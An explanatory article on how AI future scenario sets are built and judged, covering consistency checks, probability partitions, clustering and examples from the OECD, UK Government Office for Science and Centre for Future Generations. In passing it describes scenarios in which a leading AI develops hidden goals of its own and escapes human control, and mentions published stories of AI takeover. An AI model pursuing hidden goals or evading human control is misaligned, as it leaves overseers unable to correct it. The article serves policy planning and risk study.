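# How to evaluate and compare sets of AI future scenarios

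## What is a scenario set, and what makes one good?

A scenario describes one possible future and, usually, the events that lead to it. A scenario set is several scenarios on the same question that are meant to be considered together. Governments, companies and research institutes write such sets when they have to plan for something they cannot predict. Artificial intelligence is a fairly recent subject for scenarios. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 computing papers from the previous decade that used scenarios to explore new technologies. Of these, 21 were mainly about AI, and all but one of those appeared in 2022 or later.

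The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) is a small example of a scenario set. It describes work in 2030 using two uncertain features: how fast AI advances and how ready workers are for it. An uncertain feature used this way is called a parameter, and the settings it can take are its values. Each parameter here has two values, which gives four combinations.

| | Widespread workforce readiness | Limited workforce readiness |
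|---|---|---|
| Exponential AI advancement | Supercharged Progress | The Age of Displacement |
| Incremental AI advancement | Co-Pilot Economy | Stalled Progress |

Other authors call parameters drivers, descriptors, axes or critical uncertainties. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI governance, defines scenarios as combinations of parameters set to particular values, and notes that they often come with a narrative. The narrative can add events that the parameters don't imply. In the Forum's Co-Pilot Economy, the two parameters are set to slow AI and ready workers, but in the narrative an "AI bubble" also burst in the mid-2020s and funding for frontier ventures dried up. The narrative therefore covers far fewer futures than its cell of the grid does. Anyone who evaluates the set has to decide whether they are judging the cells or the narratives.

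### Kahn, Wilson and Wack

Herman Kahn, a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, brought scenarios into planning in the 1950s, when he showed the US Air Force alternative paths to a nuclear war. In the paraphrase given by *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), he and Anthony Wiener later defined a scenario as an imagined chain of events that an analyst writes to show what causes what and where somebody has to make a choice. Kahn stresses in the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* that a scenario is "not used as a predictive device".

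Ian Wilson at General Electric and Pierre Wack at Royal Dutch Shell then brought the idea into corporate planning. According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009), they also changed the meaning of "scenario" from a path, as Kahn had used it, to an alternative end state, regardless of the steps that led there. Wilson's team assigned intuitive probabilities to its four futures for the American consumer market, but Wack rejected the practice. The field has never quite settled on what the term means, and *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) reports "so much confusion" among scholars about what a scenario is.

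Wack's first trial, at Shell's French company in 1970, used a grid like the Forum's. According to Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, it crossed the supply of natural gas (large or small) with the French oil regime (liberalised or unchanged). The four combinations disappointed him because they led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. By September 1972, his team at the central offices had developed six scenarios in two families: an A family in which an oil supply disruption arrived around 1975, and a B family in which energy supplies somehow proved sufficient. The oil embargo in the autumn of 1973 made the method famous.

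### Forecasts, single stories and lists of risks

A forecast puts a probability or a date on a stated event. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. Anyone will be able to score that forecast by the end of 2040 at the latest. Under the Brier rule, the penalty is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). If the event happens, a 60% forecast gets a penalty of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast and 0 for a perfect one. The Age of Displacement can't be scored this way because the Forum gave it no probability and never predicted it.

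Wack complained that forecasters usually assume tomorrow will resemble today, so their forecasts hold up until conditions change and then fail just when a planner needs them. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast from five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. This is a good reason to distrust a single number, though it doesn't show that scenarios would have served anyone better. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest combining the two by using forecasts to structure scenarios. They cite surveys of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047, between 2022 and 2023. A date that unstable is hard to plan around, but a planner can still prepare for both an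 early and a late arrival.

A single detailed story can be vivid and carefully argued. *AI 2027*, for example, closely follows one chain of events before it forks into two endings. But Kahn noted that scenarios dramatise the possibilities they focus on and "may do little or nothing for the possibilities they do not focus on". The usual remedy is to write a set of scenarios that covers different possibilities. Spaniol and Rowland include this in their definition, which says that scenarios come in sets as "meaningful alternatives to one another".

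A scenario set also differs from a list of risks because its scenarios are alternatives. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, list malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs, all of which could occur in the same year. Convergence Analysis calls such risks threat models and uses them within scenarios. The analyst takes one scenario, works out which pathways to catastrophe are possible in it, and checks whether a given strategy would block them.

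### The five usual criteria

Abdelwahed and colleagues set out five criteria that scenario planners commonly use to judge their work. Each scenario should be plausible, internally consistent, relevant and challenging, and the scenarios in a set should differ from one another. The list probably goes back to Ian Wilson, the planner from General Electric. *Designing Solutions for Uncertain Futures* (Gall, Vallet and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1998 work by Wilson and a 2008 study by Kosow and Gaßner for a longer list that includes consistency, distinctness and "decision making utility", which is close to what others call relevance.

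A scenario is plausible if it could happen, even if it is unlikely. Kahn thought plausibility was a great virtue, but he warned planners not to limit themselves to the most plausible cases. He wrote that many real sequences of events seem believable only because they occurred, and that "a man who knew no history might not believe any". A reviewer who removes whatever feels odd will also remove some of the surprises that the exercise was meant to find.

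A scenario is internally consistent if all its parts can be true together. Abdelwahed and colleagues give the example of an oil cartel that imposes an embargo and then splits, while the embargo stays in force. Each event is possible when it happens, but the scenario ends with an embargo enforced by a cartel that no longer acts together. An AI scenario would be inconsistent in the same way if companies allowed no AI system to act without human approval, yet autonomous agents ran most supply chains.

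Relevance and challenge both depend on the reader. A scenario is relevant when it bears on a decision the reader faces, and challenging when it contradicts what the reader's organisation already expects. Those expectations change, so a scenario that challenged officials in 2023 could seem unremarkable three years later. The UK's Government Office for Science wrote a set of AI scenarios in 2023 and replaced it in 2026. The new report, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), cites measurements by the evaluation group METR. The length of software task that frontier models could finish about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

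A set is differentiated when its scenarios differ in structure rather than varying one base case. Wack's example of an undifferentiated set was a pair of scenarios with oil at $20 or $40 a barrel. Sets that vary only the date of human-level AI risk the same failure. The economist Anton Korinek's three cases (business as usual, human-level AI in about 20 years, and human-level AI in about 5) are differentiated only if someone works out how life in the five-year scenario differs in kind from life in the other two.

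These criteria are rules of a craft, and little research supports them. In *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025) note how little work exists on what makes a scenario good. A case from Shell shows why caution is needed. Before the 1972 families, Wack's team wrote four global scenarios: a surprise-free future, one in which oil states tripled their tax take, one with low growth, and one with a shift to coal and nuclear power. By Wack's account, the scenarios covered a wide span and each was internally consistent, but top management could do nothing with them.

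The five criteria also don't cover whether two scenarios overlap, or whether some futures fall outside all of them. For example, "AI causes mass unemployment" and "a few firms control AI" differ in structure, but both could come true together. The criteria may leave out overlap because Wack's followers mostly refused to use probabilities, and overlap does little harm without them.

### What the set is for

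Overlap between scenarios is a serious problem when they are assigned probabilities. Suppose somebody gives mass unemployment 40%, control by a few firms 50%, and both together 30%. The chance of at least one of them is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) = 40 + 50 − 30 = 60%, not the 90% that the two scenarios add up to, so 40% of the probability lies in futures that neither describes. A set that will be given probabilities must therefore be a partition, meaning that its scenarios are mutually exclusive (no future fits two) and exhaustive (every future fits at least one). The Forum's grid could become a partition if someone fixed a threshold on each parameter, for instance by calling AI advancement exponential when a named measure at least doubles every year and incremental in all other cases. The Forum sets no such thresholds, and its stories could not form a partition anyway because they include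 events such as bubbles and crashes.

The survey by Murphy and colleagues shows how easily a scenario set can omit a possible future. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked experts what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as "best matching" reality. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a critic objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, such as AI that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. No scenario described stagnation. One of the survey's authors replied that, under the "best matching" wording, any slower future counts as the slow scenario.

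The reply is right on its own point, and METR's twelve-hour figure suggests that AI has since come near that part of the slow scenario. But the wording changes what the numbers mean. The average expert expected 23% of panellists to call the rapid scenario the closest of the three, which is different from giving it a 23% chance of coming true. The institute has since reworded its report.

A set for stress-testing plans needs range and severity instead. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Overlap hardly matters here, because a plan that breaks in two similar futures is a broken plan either way. They add that preparing for hard cases often yields tools that work in easier ones. Often, but preparation can also be wasted,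 and so the range has to include mild futures. In 1973 Shell's planners wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the oil disruption came 5 or 15 years late. They considered both illusions, and used them to measure how much the company would regret having prepared too soon. (Regret is also the basis of one of the formal rules for choosing a plan without probabilities.)

Contrast between scenarios matters most when a set is meant to start a discussion. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios chosen partly as "thought-provoking, diverse jumping-off points". A set with this purpose can even include an implausible scenario. One of Shell's 1972 scenarios, which its planners called "three miracles", needed huge oil finds in every region at once, producer countries willing to drain their reserves, and no war or accident that would call for spare capacity. Wack's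 team included it because it was so improbable. It showed managers what would have to happen for their own expectation of business as usual to come true. The managers paid attention, though Wack thought that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on what they had heard.

### One set, two verdicts

The Government Office for Science built its 2026 set for stress-testing, and it suits that purpose well. It has six parameters and five scenarios, which cover a wide range. AI progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates in Take-Off until AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Security measures struggle to contain many harms even in Open Frontier, so a department cannot assume that slower progress is safe. A stress test should also reveal where a policy would work and where it would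 fail. A retraining programme, for example, might look sound in Augmented Growth, where many new roles appear, but hopeless in Transformation Economy, where humans are no longer involved in most tasks.

This set would not work for a minister who wants a probability for each scenario. The report states that its scenarios are not mutually exclusive and that the real future could move from one to another, so a Britain that moved from Augmented Growth to Transformation Economy in 2029 would count towards both. The set also has no scenario in which AI takes off and stays under control, because Take-Off includes misaligned systems that pose severe risks. Finally, the scenarios leave out any intervention by the UK government, so each probability would apply only if the government did not intervene.

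The report puts likelihoods outside its scope, so none of this is a fault in it. Somebody could convert the set into one whose scenarios can be given probabilities, by setting thresholds on all six parameters and adding a sixth scenario for everything else. That scenario might well get the largest probability, but no department could test a policy against it, because it doesn't describe any particular world.

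## How are sets of AI scenarios built?

The number of possible combinations grows fast as authors add parameters. The World Economic Forum's grid has only 4, but six parameters with two values each give 64, and fourteen with three or four values each give millions. Few people will read even 64 scenarios, so authors need to reduce the combinations to a handful, and construction methods differ mainly in how they do this.

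### One parameter

Korinek's three cases differ only in the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people can. One parameter with three values gives three scenarios, so there is nothing to filter. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, also built a set by varying one parameter. According to Convergence Analysis, Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* contains an optimistic, an intermediate and a pessimistic scenario, which differ in how hard it is to make advanced AI safe.

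Each of these sets leaves out what the other varies, which can change the advice a reader takes away. AGI in 20 years looks safer than AGI in 5 because it leaves more time to prepare, but if making AI safe turns out to be easy, people might reasonably want its benefits sooner. Convergence Analysis makes this point with a grid of nine scenarios that combines timelines with the difficulty of making AI safe. Someone who studied timelines alone would miss it. Korinek's choice of values also matters, because a reader who expects AGI in 11 years has to decide whether to plan for "about 5 years" or "about 20 years."

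The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026) is a more elaborate set of the same kind. Its parameter is the pace of progress in the most advanced AI after 2025, with four values: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The team reviewed research, interviewed experts, scanned for early signs of change and extended past trends, using information up to October 2025.

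The team used nine indicators of AI capability to describe what each pace would mean in practice. OECD staff and more than 50 outside experts had derived the indicators from human psychology, and each runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level.

| Indicator | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | 2030 if progress slows | 2030 if progress continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 |
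| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 |

If progress accelerates, AI equals or surpasses people on most or all cognitive abilities, though robots still largely lag behind them.

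The set has one parameter, the overall pace of progress, although the table lists nine scores. Hobbs and colleagues assume that the capabilities keep improving at roughly their current rates relative to one another, so the overall pace determines all nine scores. They relax this assumption in eight variants, two for each scenario. In "Forgetful AI", for example, progress continues but memory stays at 3, which also holds social interaction and problem solving one level lower.

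The team also estimated how long a task AI will be able to finish at least half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For software engineering, it started from about 2 hours in 2025 and assumed a doubling every seven months. About eight doublings fit in by mid-2030, which gives 2 × 2⁸ = 512 hours, or 21 days of 24 hours. The OECD's figure for continued progress is 24 days. In the slower scenario, each doubling takes 30% longer. If that means 30% longer than the previous doubling, between four and five doublings fit in, which gives the OECD's figure of 2 days. If progress stalls, the task length doubles only once more, to 4 hours.

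The difference between 2 days and 24 days comes from one assumed percentage. If each doubling took 10% longer than the last, the same arithmetic would give about 6 days, and it isn't obvious whether that future counts as slowing or continuing. METR's measurement has already passed the figure for a stall, reaching 12 hours in February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the paper described.

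A single parameter also doesn't distinguish between causes. Progress might stall because training methods reach a limit, because investors pull out or because governments step in, and Hobbs and colleagues list all of these under the same scenario. A finance ministry would want to know which cause it was dealing with. Hobbs and colleagues give arguments for and against each trajectory. For instance, they cite as evidence against a marked slowdown an estimate that the computing power needed for a fixed level of AI performance halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They conclude that the evidence can't rule out any of the four trajectories.

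### Combining a few parameters by judgement

The Government Office for Science built its original set in 2023 from five parameters, each with two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, giving 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team tested every outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

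The team removed 19 combinations because it judged that they couldn't happen. The experts then voted to keep 5 of the remaining 13, which they thought were worth reading about. The other eight had also passed the office's own test of coherence, so their absence isn't a sign that they can't happen.

For the 2026 set, the office made worker displacement a separate parameter from AI adoption, for a total of six, and scored each from 1 to 5.

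| Parameter | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

A high score for distribution means many developers compete and the best AI is cheap and open to all. A high score for security means AI systems behave as intended and people misuse them less. Capability takes only three values, which the office calls trajectories. A score of 1 means AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, 3 means it matches most people at most of them, and 5 means it outperforms experts at virtually all of them.

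Six parameters on a five-point scale allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and the office published five. It acknowledges that it generally assumed better AI would spread further, and every scenario that scores 3 or higher on capability scores 4 or 5 on adoption. It also acknowledges that law, culture or limited access could keep a very capable AI out of most workplaces, but none of the five scenarios describes that future. In its glossary, the office recommends independent parameters, but capability and adoption can't be independent if one usually drives the other.

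The team also chose to define the ends of each scale relative to the present and to what could plausibly happen by 2030, so even a 1 on capability means AI substantially better than today's. The UK set therefore has no counterpart to the OECD scenario in which progress stalls. The office's table of axes describes only the two ends of each scale, so readers have to trust the team on what separates a 3 from a 4 on security.

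What counts as a parameter also depends on who the set is for. Convergence Analysis points out that one actor may be able to change a condition that is fixed for another. UK policy is uncertain too, but the office left it out because its readers make that policy. The Department of Health and Social Care later adapted the set and treated high AI capability as given, because it mainly wanted to know how the health system would use AI. It kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This saved work, but it removed both scenarios in which progress slows, so the department could not use the set to test how a health strategy that relies on AI getting much better would fare if it didn't.

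### When there are too many combinations to read

Convergence Analysis estimates that people can reason directly about every combination of up to about four to six parameters, depending on how many values each has. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield reached that limit with five parameters when they asked whether EU competition law would still work under different kinds of AI development. Four parameters had three values each: the most important input to AI progress, the speed of development, the capability of the systems and the number of leading developers. The fifth had six values, covering whether the developers were companies or states and whether they competed or cooperated. That gives 3⁴ × 6 = 486 combinations.

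Hua and Belfield considered each parameter separately, which gave them 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 6 = 18 cases to evaluate instead of 486 combinations. They found that competition law would remain a strong means of control in some cases and become much weaker in others. This shortcut misses interactions between the parameters, as does considering timelines without asking how hard safety is. For example, a regulator might cope with either very fast development or a single dominant developer alone, but fail when it faces both.

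The number 486 also depends on the choice of parameters. A short version of the study, Verfassungsblog's *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), includes a sixth, the technical architecture of the AI. With three values, it would triple the total to 1,458. The thresholds are also imprecise. Hua and Belfield measure speed by the time between "an arbitrary set of benchmarks", so two readers who picked different benchmarks could disagree about whether development was fast.

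Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, went much further. The authors, from the US National Intelligence University, chose 14 parameters, including the capability of AI, the speed of the transition, the region that gets there first and the strength of companies' safety standards. Four of these have four values and ten have three, so there are 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. (The authors count 47 values in all, but their list has 46, and so does the multiplication.)

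The team started with general morphological analysis, a method that lists all the combinations of values and then removes those that contain incompatible ones. They added a survey in which respondents rated each value separately, first for its likelihood and then for its impact on society and security. The team received 79 responses on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many people found harder to judge.

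Kilian and colleagues then averaged the scores of each pair of values. AGI-level capability had a likelihood of 0.51 and an impact of 0.74, while a "competitive" takeoff, in which companies and governments deliberately race ahead, had 0.55 and 0.50. The pair received a likelihood of 0.53 and an impact of about 0.6. They then used a clustering algorithm called k-means to sort 1,120 such pairs into four groups. The analyst chooses the number of groups, and k-means places that many centres among the data points. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. Finally, they assigned values to the groups and wrote a narrative for each group.

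The resulting scenarios range from low to high impact. In Balancing Act, AI stays weak, countries turn inward and advanced AI takes more than 40 years to arrive. In Accelerating Change, technology giants in several countries gain power faster than institutions can respond. In Shadow Intelligent Networks, abilities emerge from many interacting systems, with no single powerful machine. In Emergence, an arms race leads to a sudden takeoff in Asia within 20 years.

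This method covers many more uncertainties than the others, but its averaging step is hard to defend. The chance that two things both happen can't be higher than the chance of the less likely one, so if the scores are probabilities, AGI and a competitive takeoff can't have a joint likelihood above 0.51. Averaging also gives fairly high scores to pairs of outcomes that contradict each other. Low capability (0.27) means AI barely improves on the systems of 2022, while a fast takeoff (0.45) means it goes from human level to superintelligence within days or less. Their average is 0.36, higher than the 0.33 that respondents gave to a slow takeoff on its own.

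A consistency check should remove a pair like that. The authors say they ran one, but it seems to have removed very little. The 46 values can form only 981 pairs across different parameters, yet 1,120 remained after the check. The survey definitions also include three routes to superintelligence, and counting these as a fifteenth parameter raises the number of possible pairs to 1,119. If that explains the 1,120, the check excluded almost nothing except pairs within the same parameter.

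Clustering groups values with similar scores, whether or not one would lead to the other. Kilian and colleagues note an odd combination in their Accelerating Change scenario, where safety standards and governance improve despite the geopolitical climate. Such surprises can be useful, but the method gives no reason to expect them. Kilian and colleagues also chose the number of scenarios themselves. When they ran a different algorithm on the correlations between values, it found two groups, one with slower takeoffs or widely spread AI and the other with fast takeoffs and central control.

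A causal diagram can handle many parameters without listing their combinations. As Convergence Analysis describes it, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, by Sam Clarke and colleagues, diagrams 26 parameters, each with parameters of its own, and uses arrows to show which ones influence which on the way to an existential catastrophe. An analyst can represent a strategy as a change to one part of the diagram and follow the arrows to see its effects. However, the arrows have to be right in advance, for a process that nobody has observed. Convergence Analysis considers this approach fragile and notes that safety engineers have largely moved away from simple chains of cause and effect.

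### Parameters for takeoff

Timelines and takeoff are easy to confuse. Timelines are about when AI reaches a given level of ability, and takeoff is about what happens from then on. AGI in five years could lead to either a slow or a fast takeoff. Korinek fixes a level of ability and varies the date on which AI reaches it. The OECD and the UK office instead fix the date at 2030 and vary the level. Their scores measure how far AI has come by then, but not whether progress was steady or came in a single leap.

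A takeoff's speed is how long it lasts, and its continuity is whether progress comes without sharp jumps. Kilian and colleagues combine the two in four types of takeoff. The slow one lasts decades, the two moderate ones last between months and a decade without a sharp break, and the fast one is a break that lasts minutes, hours or days while an AI improves itself. None of these types covers a sudden jump followed by years of slow gains. The two moderate takeoffs have the same speed and continuity, but the change surprises people in the "uncontrolled" one, while governments and companies expect and pursue it in the "competitive" one.

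The number of leading actors matters because it affects who could stop, share or abuse the technology. Kilian and colleagues distinguish between AI that stays inside one laboratory or government programme, AI from leading companies in several countries, and AI that anyone can get through open-source networks. Hua and Belfield count only developers with comparable capability, which suits competition law better because a market with one strong firm and nine weak ones isn't very competitive.

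Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals that its developers intended. It needs a separate parameter because it can vary while speed and the number of actors stay the same. A fast takeoff in a single laboratory could give that laboratory enormous power if its AI is aligned, or leave nobody in control if it isn't. In 2021, Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin used alignment, speed and the number of powerful systems to distinguish between published stories of AI takeover. Kilian and colleagues split alignment into narrower parameters, one for whether current safety techniques will work on more advanced systems and another for which kind of technical failure will be the most dangerous.

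Careful definitions don't help much if the values overlap. In the survey by Kilian and colleagues, the short timeline means high-level AI before 2040 and the middle one means between 2035 and 2070, so AI that arrived in 2037 would fit both. Kilian and colleagues told respondents to rate each value independently, and the likelihoods for the three timelines add up to 151%, so they can't be the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes.

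### Parameters for deployment

The UK set has separate parameters for what AI can do, who can access it, how widely people use it and how this affects jobs, because a powerful AI changes little if nobody uses it. The scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy show why this separation is useful. Both have a capability score of 3, and in both AI can automate most of a remote worker's tasks. In Augmented Growth, however, law, social preference and scarce computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate many remote-worker roles, and only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones.

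The office's adoption parameter also combines how many people and firms use AI with how much freedom they give it. A country where everyone uses a chatbot to draft letters and a country where a few banks let agents move money unsupervised might both score 3, yet they would need quite different rules. The health department's version has the same parameter but uses it to assess whether adoption builds up the UK's own capability or ties the country to a foreign platform.

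Labour displacement differs from the other deployment parameters because it is mostly a result. The World Economic Forum instead varies how ready workers are for AI, which is closer to a cause and is something a government can try to change. Both choices are legitimate, but they suit different tests. For example, Transformation Economy fixes displacement at 4. If an official tests a retraining scheme in that scenario and the scheme works, the displacement score should fall, which contradicts the scenario as the office wrote it.

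### Parameters for misuse

Most general sets cover misuse only briefly. Kilian and colleagues make it one of three values for the dominant type of risk. The UK office scores misuse and AI that escapes human control on a single security scale, although one risk can be high while the other is low. Take-Off has the lowest security score in the set because the leading AI has developed hidden goals of its own, yet its safeguards against users who try to trick it are robust. In Open Frontier, by contrast, criminals and hostile states can easily strip the safeguards from open models. A department that prepares for cyberattacks would learn more from separate scores for the two risks.

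A misuse scenario has to specify who attacks, what they want, what resources they have, what they attack and which safeguards they face. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, divides resources into technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. With three levels for each, resources alone would give 3⁶ = 729 possible attackers, not counting differences in motive or target.

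Zhang found that developers who test their models for dangerous abilities often leave these details implicit or describe them inconsistently, which makes results hard to compare. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Readers can infer little from this about a lone amateur with a month to spare, who would need much more help from the model but might also be harder to detect. Zhang proposes that evaluators write down the attacker's profile before they run a test, much as medical researchers register their planned analysis before a trial.

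Safeguards depend partly on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can update filters, watch for abuse and cut users off. Once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), it can do none of these things, and it can't take the weights back. A scenario with a higher score for distribution therefore tends to have less protection against misuse. The UK office's Open Frontier scenario fits this pattern, with distribution at 5 and security at 2.

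### Whose judgement?

Experts shape all of these sets, except perhaps the simplest, and those experts are not a random sample. Kilian and colleagues sought respondents at universities, AI companies, defence and intelligence bodies, online alignment forums and conferences on existential risk. People who spend time on alignment forums presumably worry about misaligned AI more than most machine-learning researchers do. In the survey, misaligned goals and system failures shared the highest likelihood of any risk, at 0.74. A different mix of respondents might have produced different clusters and therefore different scenarios.

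Kilian and colleagues report that respondents with only basic knowledge gave scattered and often extreme ratings, while those with more experience stayed closer to the average. The experienced respondents may have agreed more closely because they knew more, or because they had read the same papers. Convergence Analysis warns that AI researchers' answers in a large survey changed with the wording of the questions. It concludes that the four scenarios have predictive value only to the extent that expert forecasts do.

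The field is also small enough for the same people to influence several sets. Korinek is on the UK office's list of outside experts who reviewed or advised on its 2026 scenarios. The list also includes a Hamish Hobbs, which is the name of the OECD paper's lead author. The UK's AI Security Institute worked on the UK set, and one of its staff contributed to the OECD's. The two sets also share some wording. In the top trajectory of each, AI-guided robots handle "complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments in many industries and roles". The UK team probably drew on the OECD paper, which came out four months earlier. There is nothing wrong with that, but a reader should hesitate to treat the two sets as independent opinions where they agree about what AI could do by 2030.

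## Can the parts of a scenario occur together?

Mechanically combining parameter values produces some scenarios that can't occur. If an analyst combines every level of AI capability with every level of adoption, one scenario will have AI that can barely write an email running most of the economy. Analysts have to remove these scenarios, and they usually find them by checking whether each pair of values can occur together.

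### Judging pairs

In a cross-consistency assessment, the filtering step of morphological analysis, the analyst lists every pair of values from different parameters and decides whether the two could hold in the same world. The analyst then deletes every combination that contains a rejected pair. Judging pairs takes much less work than judging whole combinations. Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations but only 144 pairs, because there are 36 ways to choose two parameters and 4 ways to set them. Each pair occurs in a quarter of all combinations, so rejecting one pair removes 128 of the 512.

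In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) developed scenarios for Earth a thousand years from now to help astronomers decide what signs of technology to look for on other planets. They described society with three parameters, which were the economy (scarcity or no scarcity), politics (rule by one, by few, by all or by none) and social structure (hierarchical or distributed). That gives 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations and 20 pairs. They scored each pair from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency) and rejected the 8 pairs that scored below 2, such as rule by one in a distributed society. Only 3 of the 16 combinations contained no rejected pair.

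Rejecting 40% of the pairs removed 81% of the combinations. The three remaining combinations use only 8 of the 12 accepted pairs. The other four pairs appear in no scenario, because no third value fits with both members of the pair. "Rule by none" disappeared altogether, although the team had included it to complete the list of political systems. A reviewer should check for values that disappear like this, because the value may be impossible or a few harsh scores may have removed it.

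The threshold for keeping a pair is also a choice. For a second group of five parameters, about technology, Haqq-Misra and colleagues kept only pairs with the top score of 3. This eliminated 50 of 113 pairs and cut the number of combinations from 360 to 11. They explain that 360 was a fairly large number and that any reduction would make the later analysis easier. That's a fair practical reason, but a score of 2 means moderate consistency on their scale, and they had accepted it for the first group.

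Checking values in pairs can also miss a conflict among three. Suppose three parameters record whether the United States, China and the European Union each own more than 40% of the world's AI chips. Any two of them could own that much, but all three can't. An analyst therefore has to check some triplets as well.

### Impossible, implausible or just not interesting

Analysts reject pairs for different reasons. Some pairs are logically contradictory by definition. For example, a world with only one AI developer can't also have fierce competition between developers. Other pairs are empirically implausible because they conflict with what the judges believe about how the world works. Judges may doubt, for instance, that a government that treats AI as its main military secret would let companies publish their best models. Analysts also reject some possible pairs as irrelevant because the intended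 readers don't need them.

Recording why each combination was deleted is useful because the reasons differ in how long they last and whom they apply to. A contradiction applies to everyone unless the definitions change. Evidence can overturn a judgement of implausibility. Irrelevance depends on the reader, so a combination that is irrelevant to a finance ministry may matter to a health ministry. The record is even more useful if someone later assigns probabilities to the set, because only the contradictions have a probability of zero. The other deleted combinations keep whatever probability they had.

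In practice, people blur the distinction between impossible and unlikely. Haqq-Misra and colleagues first describe their filter as removing what is logically impossible or paradoxical, but soon afterwards they say it also removes qualities that are merely unlikely.

### From 512 combinations to five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published the rules behind its five AI scenarios. It started with 25 candidate parameters and narrowed them to nine that would affect policy decisions and were as causally independent of one another as possible. For example, it excluded public backlash because backlash would mostly act through other parameters, and job loss because it is mostly a result. Each of the nine is either true or false.

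| Parameter | What "yes" means |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI agents reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated research | AI agents can speed up AI research and development at least threefold |
| Guardrails | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools are good enough to prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI to its developer's goals even when people can no longer check its work |
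| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Open weights | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations |
| US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched huge projects to gain a decisive advantage through AI |
| Safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, EU and China, have agreed binding limits on AI development |

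CFG then judged pairs and triplets of values and published four exclusion rules. Applied one after another, they shrink the list as follows.

| The rule deletes every world with | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| (no rule yet) | 512 |
| No automated research and no scalable alignment | 384 |
| No automated research, but US–China rivalry | 320 |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, without a safety agreement | 280 |
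| Open weights and inadequate guardrails | 210 |

The total is easy to verify because the rules split the parameters into separate groups. No rule involves useful agents, so that parameter keeps its 2 options. If AI has automated research, alignment and rivalry can each be true or false, which gives 4 combinations. If it hasn't, the rules require alignment and forbid rivalry, which adds 1 more, for a total of 5. One rule removes 1 of the 8 combinations of the front-runner, the US lead and the agreement, leaving 7. Another removes 1 of the 4 combinations of open weights and guardrails, leaving 3. Multiplying the four counts gives 2 × 5 × 7 × 3 = 210.

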